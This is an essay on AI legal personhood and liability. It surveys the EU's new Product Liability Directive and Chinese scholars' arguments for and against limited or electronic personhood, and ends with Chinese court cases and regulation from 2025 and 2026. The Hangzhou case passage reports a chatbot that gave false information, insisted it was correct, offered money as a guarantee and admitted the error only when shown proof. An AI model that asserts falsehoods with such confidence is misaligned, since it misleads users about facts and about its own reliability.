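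The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale if it still controlled the software, which includes being able to supply updates.

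This largely closes the gap that the robot in Lyon illustrated. The robot's maker can be liable for its habit of driving too close to parked cars if the maker can still update the software. The car's owner must still show that the robot was defective, but a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The directive does not cover damage to a car used only for business, accidents without a defect, or purely financial losses, such as those of a customer whose AI agent makes a disastrous investment. In these cases, victims have to rely on contracts and member states' laws, under which the defendant is still a person or an organisation.

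## Chinese arguments for limited personhood and the replies to them

Most of the Chinese scholars who supported personhood for AI in 2017 and 2018 favored a weaker status than that of a human being or a company. Like the European Parliament, they wanted victims to receive compensation. Several also argued that AI already had abilities that qualified it to be a legal subject, a claim the Parliament's resolution did not make.

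### Yuan Zeng's limited personhood

Yuan Zeng, a scholar of civil and maritime law, proposed limited personhood for AI in *人工智能有限法律人格审视*, published in *东方法学* (*Oriental Law*), issue 5, 2017. In Sun's summary, Yuan argues that AI can hold rights and bear duties because it can act independently, but that its personhood must be limited because it can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent. The delivery robot in Wuhan, for example, chooses its own path past the parked car but has no money for the repair. Yuan would deal with this through compulsory liability insurance and a clear rule on who is responsible. He also wanted human-centred supervision and an AI development law to keep AI's growth within limits that people could control.

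The guide dog shows that the ability to act is not enough to qualify something to hold rights. Yuan's point about consequences also counts against personhood, because if a robot cannot bear them, an existing legal subject must.

Yuan (2020), in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视*, kept limited personhood but defended it on practical grounds. The law had extended personhood to meet practical needs, notably to companies, and he thought AI called for a similar arrangement. His first rule of liability was now to "pierce the AI veil". The phrase comes from company law, where courts make shareholders pay a company's debts only in exceptional cases of abuse. As a first rule, it would presumably let courts hold the people behind the AI liable from the start. This would protect victims much better than a robot with a small insurance policy, but limited personhood would then have little practical effect.

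### Personhood by registration

Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei objected to the word "limited". In a 2017 conference paper that Sun also summarises, they argued that limited personhood merely cuts down the legal capacity of a human being. Because AI is a human creation, they proposed using a legal fiction to give it an independent personhood, separate from that of humans and lower in rank. AI systems would go on a register modelled on the one for juridical persons.

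In *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018) called this status "fictional" personhood. They considered it a precondition for settling who owns what AI produces and who is liable for the harm it causes. They put the rights of humans first and wanted the scheme to prevent AI from becoming a "superhuman" subject.

Chinese courts have since shown that AI does not need legal personhood for them to decide who owns the text or pictures it generates, as in the Tencent case. A register of AI systems could still help victims, but it would not require personhood either, since China already registers cars and drones and both remain legal objects.

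*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024), a later defence of the legal fiction, calls for further rules that such a status would need. They cover how an AI subject begins and ends, its property and liability, and a supervisor for it. Each added rule makes the AI subject more like a company.

### Guo Shaofei's electronic person

In *“电子人”法律主体论*, Guo Shaofei (2018) went further and proposed the electronic person as a new type of legal subject alongside natural and juridical persons. Guo defines it as a machine or system that has features of human intelligence, acts autonomously and is built with electronic technology. The definition includes software without a body but excludes simple automation, such as a cash machine that can only follow fixed steps.

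Guo's practical argument is that governments had already begun to recognise AI as a person. In November 2010 Paro, a Japanese therapy robot in the shape of a baby seal, was entered in a household register with its inventor as its father. In February 2016 the American road safety agency told Google that the software in its driverless car could count as the "driver" under federal law. Guo also cites Sophia's citizenship and the European Parliament's resolution, and concludes that the world's three largest economies were inclined to recognise AI as a subject.

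These precedents don't support limited personhood for AI. The American agency was interpreting safety standards written for cars with human drivers, and counting as a "driver" under those standards does not enable a system to own property or owe money. Paro's entry in a Japanese family register did not give it a family member's inheritance rights. The European text asked for a study of legal status for robots and did not grant that status.

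The historical argument is that the law has repeatedly admitted new subjects, including some that are not alive, so it could admit another. This is true, but it shows only that a legislature could create electronic persons. Guo's theoretical argument is that AI deserves legal personhood because it has the substance, abilities and moral capacity of a legal subject. Guo would judge AI's mind by its behaviour, so a driverless car that waits at a red light and avoids pedestrians would show perception, judgement and the ability to act, much as a human driver does.

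Guo concedes that AI's self-awareness and reason were still weak, and that its responsibility would remain unclear until the law gave it property and a basis for liability. This damages the argument, because AI would acquire responsibility, one of the qualities of a subject, only after the law had made it a subject.

### The care robot's expensive order

Guo's most concrete example is a care robot that detects that household supplies are running low and orders more. It chooses good but expensive products that the patient thinks are not worth the price. Guo writes that if the robot is an object, the patient bears all the consequences of the purchase, so patients will trust their robots less and spend more time supervising them. If the robot is an electronic person, it can be the patient's agent, and the law of agency will resolve the matter at a lower cost.

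An agent acting within its authority binds the principal. If the patient told the robot simply to keep the cupboard full and the order comes to 900 yuan, the patient owes that amount, just as if the robot were an object.

The result can differ if the patient had set a limit of 300 yuan. The robot has then exceeded its authority, and the patient can refuse the order unless the shop had good reason to believe that the robot was authorised. A shop that receives an ordinary order from a care robot will often have such a reason. If the shop had no such reason but acted in good faith, the Civil Code allows it to claim payment for the goods or compensation from the agent, but the robot has no money to pay either.

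Agency therefore helps the patient in only a few cases, and in those cases it may leave the shop with a worthless claim. A spending limit in the robot's payment account would prevent the problem. Chinese consumers can also return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason.

Acting for someone else does not require personhood. *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* (Yang and Fanaei, 2023) describes a theory that compares robots to Roman slaves, who had no rights but could act for their masters, who bore the consequences. China chose a simpler rule in its E-Commerce Law of August 2018, a few months after Guo's article. When a party to an online transaction uses an automated system to make a contract, the contract binds that party.

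### Companies, animals and robots

Supporters of personhood often ask why a robot cannot be a legal subject if a company can. Feng Jie (2019) gives the most detailed Chinese reply in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*. A company acts through human beings, and its rights and debts ultimately belong to its members, who share in its property. A robot has no members, and no human acts on its behalf because it acts by itself. The law attributes the results of its actions to humans, rather than attributing the results of human actions to the robot.

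Feng Jie thinks a robot is closer to an animal. A legal subject must be able to understand that it ought or ought not to do something. A chimpanzee that is beaten for taking another's banana will stop taking bananas, but it has learned only that taking them leads to a beating, not that taking them is wrong. Feng Jie argues that robots adjust their behaviour in the same way.

Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, reports that Wu also distinguished robots from companies. Wu held that robots lack 心性 and 灵性, roughly human inner nature and spirit, and so are not comparable to a group of people with human intelligence. He considered it questionable to treat robots as persons by legal fiction. This objection is separate from his argument about control, so he was even less likely to have accepted a robot as a subject merely because nobody controlled it.

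Shi replies that some human beings also lack these qualities but are still legal subjects. This reply also counts against Feng Jie's argument, because a newborn baby understands less about duties than a chimpanzee does. A legal subject also doesn't have to consist of humans. The Whanganui River is a legal subject under a New Zealand statute, which has two people appointed to act for it. Feng Jie's comparison explains how companies work, but a legislature could still give a robot a human representative.

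The claim about understanding is also outdated. Language models can explain why a contract binds someone who regrets signing it, and can apply that reasoning to a new case. They clearly do more than avoid punishment, though it is still disputed whether they understand the rule as people do.

Feng Jie is more convincing about the word "limited". A company has fewer rights than a human being, since it cannot marry or vote, but it is fully a legal subject. So limiting what a subject may do does not create a status halfway between subject and object. Anyone who proposes limited personhood still has to show why the robot should be a subject.

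### Where the robot's money would come from

Zheng Ge objects, as Sun reports, that electronic personhood for robots is redundant because a human still pays in the end. Taken literally, this would make companies redundant too, because their losses also end up with people. But a company's legal personhood determines how those losses are divided among people. As Feng Jie explains, a company's creditors have a claim on its assets ahead of the shareholders' private creditors, while limited liability protects the shareholders. Zheng's objection is better put as a question about who would benefit from similar protection for robots.

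In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot insured for 1 million yuan knocks down a cyclist, whose medical costs and lost earnings come to 3 million. If the robot is an object and the courier company is liable, the insurer pays 1 million and the company owes the other 2 million. If the robot is the only debtor, the cyclist receives 1 million and bears the rest of the loss, so the company saves 2 million without reducing the risk of accidents.

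Feng Jie compares this to a pet owner who sets aside a fixed sum as the pet's "own" property and refuses to pay a bitten passer-by anything more. The remedies Feng Jie lists, like most of the European Parliament's options, work without making the robot a person. A compensation fund can itself be a juridical person.

Some Chinese proposals would give driverless cars an "instrumental personhood" backed by money from makers, developers and drivers. In reply, Feng Jue (2020) asks in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* where a car's assets would come from. Companies are useful partly because they pool scattered money, whereas a separate fund for every car would divide it. If the courier company in the invented example set aside 1 million yuan for each of 100 robots, it would tie up 100 million, but the cyclist could still claim only 1 million. Ordinary insurance pools the premiums of many cars to pay for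 the few that crash.

Feng Jue also considers whether a car could earn its own assets. In Rome, slaves and sons traded with property that the head of the family had set aside for them, and a driverless taxi does collect fares. But running every taxi as a separate business would cost more than having one company run the fleet. Feng Jue also opposes replacing liability with a compensation fund at this stage. A software failure or cyberattack could disable many cars at once, so the fund would tend to hold too much money or too little. Makers who remain fully liable also have more reason to improve their cars.

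### Shi Guanbin and Yang Lixin

Shi finds no doctrinal bar to making AI a civil subject, but no pressing need to do so. In Shi's view, personhood for AI would degrade human beings no more than corporate personhood does, so whether to grant it depends on what is useful to people.

Under Shi's proposal, compulsory insurance would give each robot its starting assets, much as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold the robot's earnings on its behalf, and victims could claim them once the insurance was used up. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If no insurer would cover the robot, it would have to stop taking part in transactions, and an owner who let it continue would be jointly liable for everything it did.

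The rule on uninsured robots protects victims, but Shi also gives the owner full ownership of the robot and the right to dispose of its property. The owner could therefore withdraw the robot's earnings daily and leave a victim with only the insurance.

Shi sees no present need for legal personhood because existing law can settle both copyright in AI output and liability for driverless cars. Shi writes that apparently no scholar had proposed personhood as the answer to driverless-car accidents, but Xu Zhongyuan had done so earlier in 2019. Feng Jue answers this proposal among others. Shi's mistake does not affect the conclusion, because product liability and insurance remain available.

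Yang Lixin, a civil law professor at Renmin University, treats robots as legal objects, although his term for their status, 人工类人格 ("artificial quasi-personhood"), seems to suggest something between a person and a thing. The term comes from a 2018 article that Shi cites. Even a robot with some consciousness, a will of its own and a role in society would lack a human body and brain, which Yang considers essential to personality. Yang and Fanaei reach the same conclusion and recommend product liability. The bodily test explains why a robot is not a natural person, but it cannot settle whether a robot could be another kind of legal subject, since companies have no bodies or brains either.

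### Agreement and disagreement with Wu on control

Like Wu, most supporters of personhood wanted humans to keep control of robots. Yuan wanted AI to remain within controllable limits, Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei feared a superhuman subject, and Shi held that robots would still belong to their owners. Unlike Wu, they thought a robot could be a legal subject and still remain under control, as a subsidiary company does.

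Guo also disagrees with Wu about the facts, arguing that even weak AI is no longer purely an object of human control. Yet Guo accepts that strong AI under ultimate human control might lack fully independent status, or even count as an object. This comes close to Wu's position, although Guo clearly favors recognition.

The opponents of limited personhood agree with Wu's conclusion, but often for reasons that would still apply if humans lost control of a robot. A robot that escaped its owner would still lack a human body, which is enough for Yang Lixin to deny it personhood, and Feng Jie would say that it still did not understand duties. Feng Jue's argument about money could change if separate funds became efficient. Zheng's argument would fail if a robot had assets that no human had provided or could claim.

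Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, argue that AI cannot be independently liable because it is under human control and has no property of its own. They add that AI can be copied and so lacks individuality. Copying is a practical problem for any register of AI subjects, because a debtor that can be duplicated in minutes is hard to identify. The lack of property is a weaker argument, since the law could let AI be given some, as founders put money into a company.

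### How China assigned liability in 2025 and 2026

A Hangzhou case has tested part of Guo's agency argument. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reported in January that in June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. When shown the university's own information, it admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

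The court held that AI is not a civil subject and cannot make a declaration of intent, the expression of will that creates a contract. It also held that AI could not act as the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the promise bound neither the chatbot nor the company. The court then examined whether the company itself had been at fault, and dismissed the claim. The decision rules out AI as an agent in Guo's sense, but a shop whose software concludes sales is still bound by them, because the E-Commerce Law binds the party that uses such a system.

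If a robot physically harms someone, the Civil Code lets the victim claim from the maker or seller if the robot was defective, and from others who were at fault. Judges have begun to explain how this applies when several firms are involved. Li (2026), in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*, reported in June that Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, had outlined "layered liability" for harm by AI-powered robots. Wang also discussed disputes over data and trade secrets as companies put robots into factories and warehouses. His outline does not have the force of statute, but it indicates how a court in one of China's main robotics centres approaches such cases.

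In *生态治理*, a September 2026 guide to robots and other embodied AI, Han Kun, a law firm that advises the industry, recommends allocating responsibility according to which company actually holds the power to decide and to control. Its questions include who chose the model, who set the limits on the machine's movements, who can update or stop it remotely, and who has the records needed to reconstruct what happened.

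For the scraped car in Wuhan, the answers might point to a software firm if its update caused the robot to pass too close, or to the courier company if it had switched off a distance limit to save time. Wu used control to explain why the robot was not a legal subject, while Han Kun uses it to decide which legal subject should answer for the robot. Han Kun's approach is a law firm's advice, not a rule of law, and the company with the most control may also hold the records that a victim needs to prove that control.

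Hangzhou's draft regulation on the embodied robot industry defines such a robot as an intelligent agent with a physical body that can perceive, decide and act. This definition would meet much of what Guo required of an electronic person, but the draft treats robots as products to develop, make and use. It has a chapter on safety management but none on the legal status of robots. National legislation may go further. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀*, notes that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law. It argues that the law should match a system's abilities to its tasks instead of working through a list of risks.
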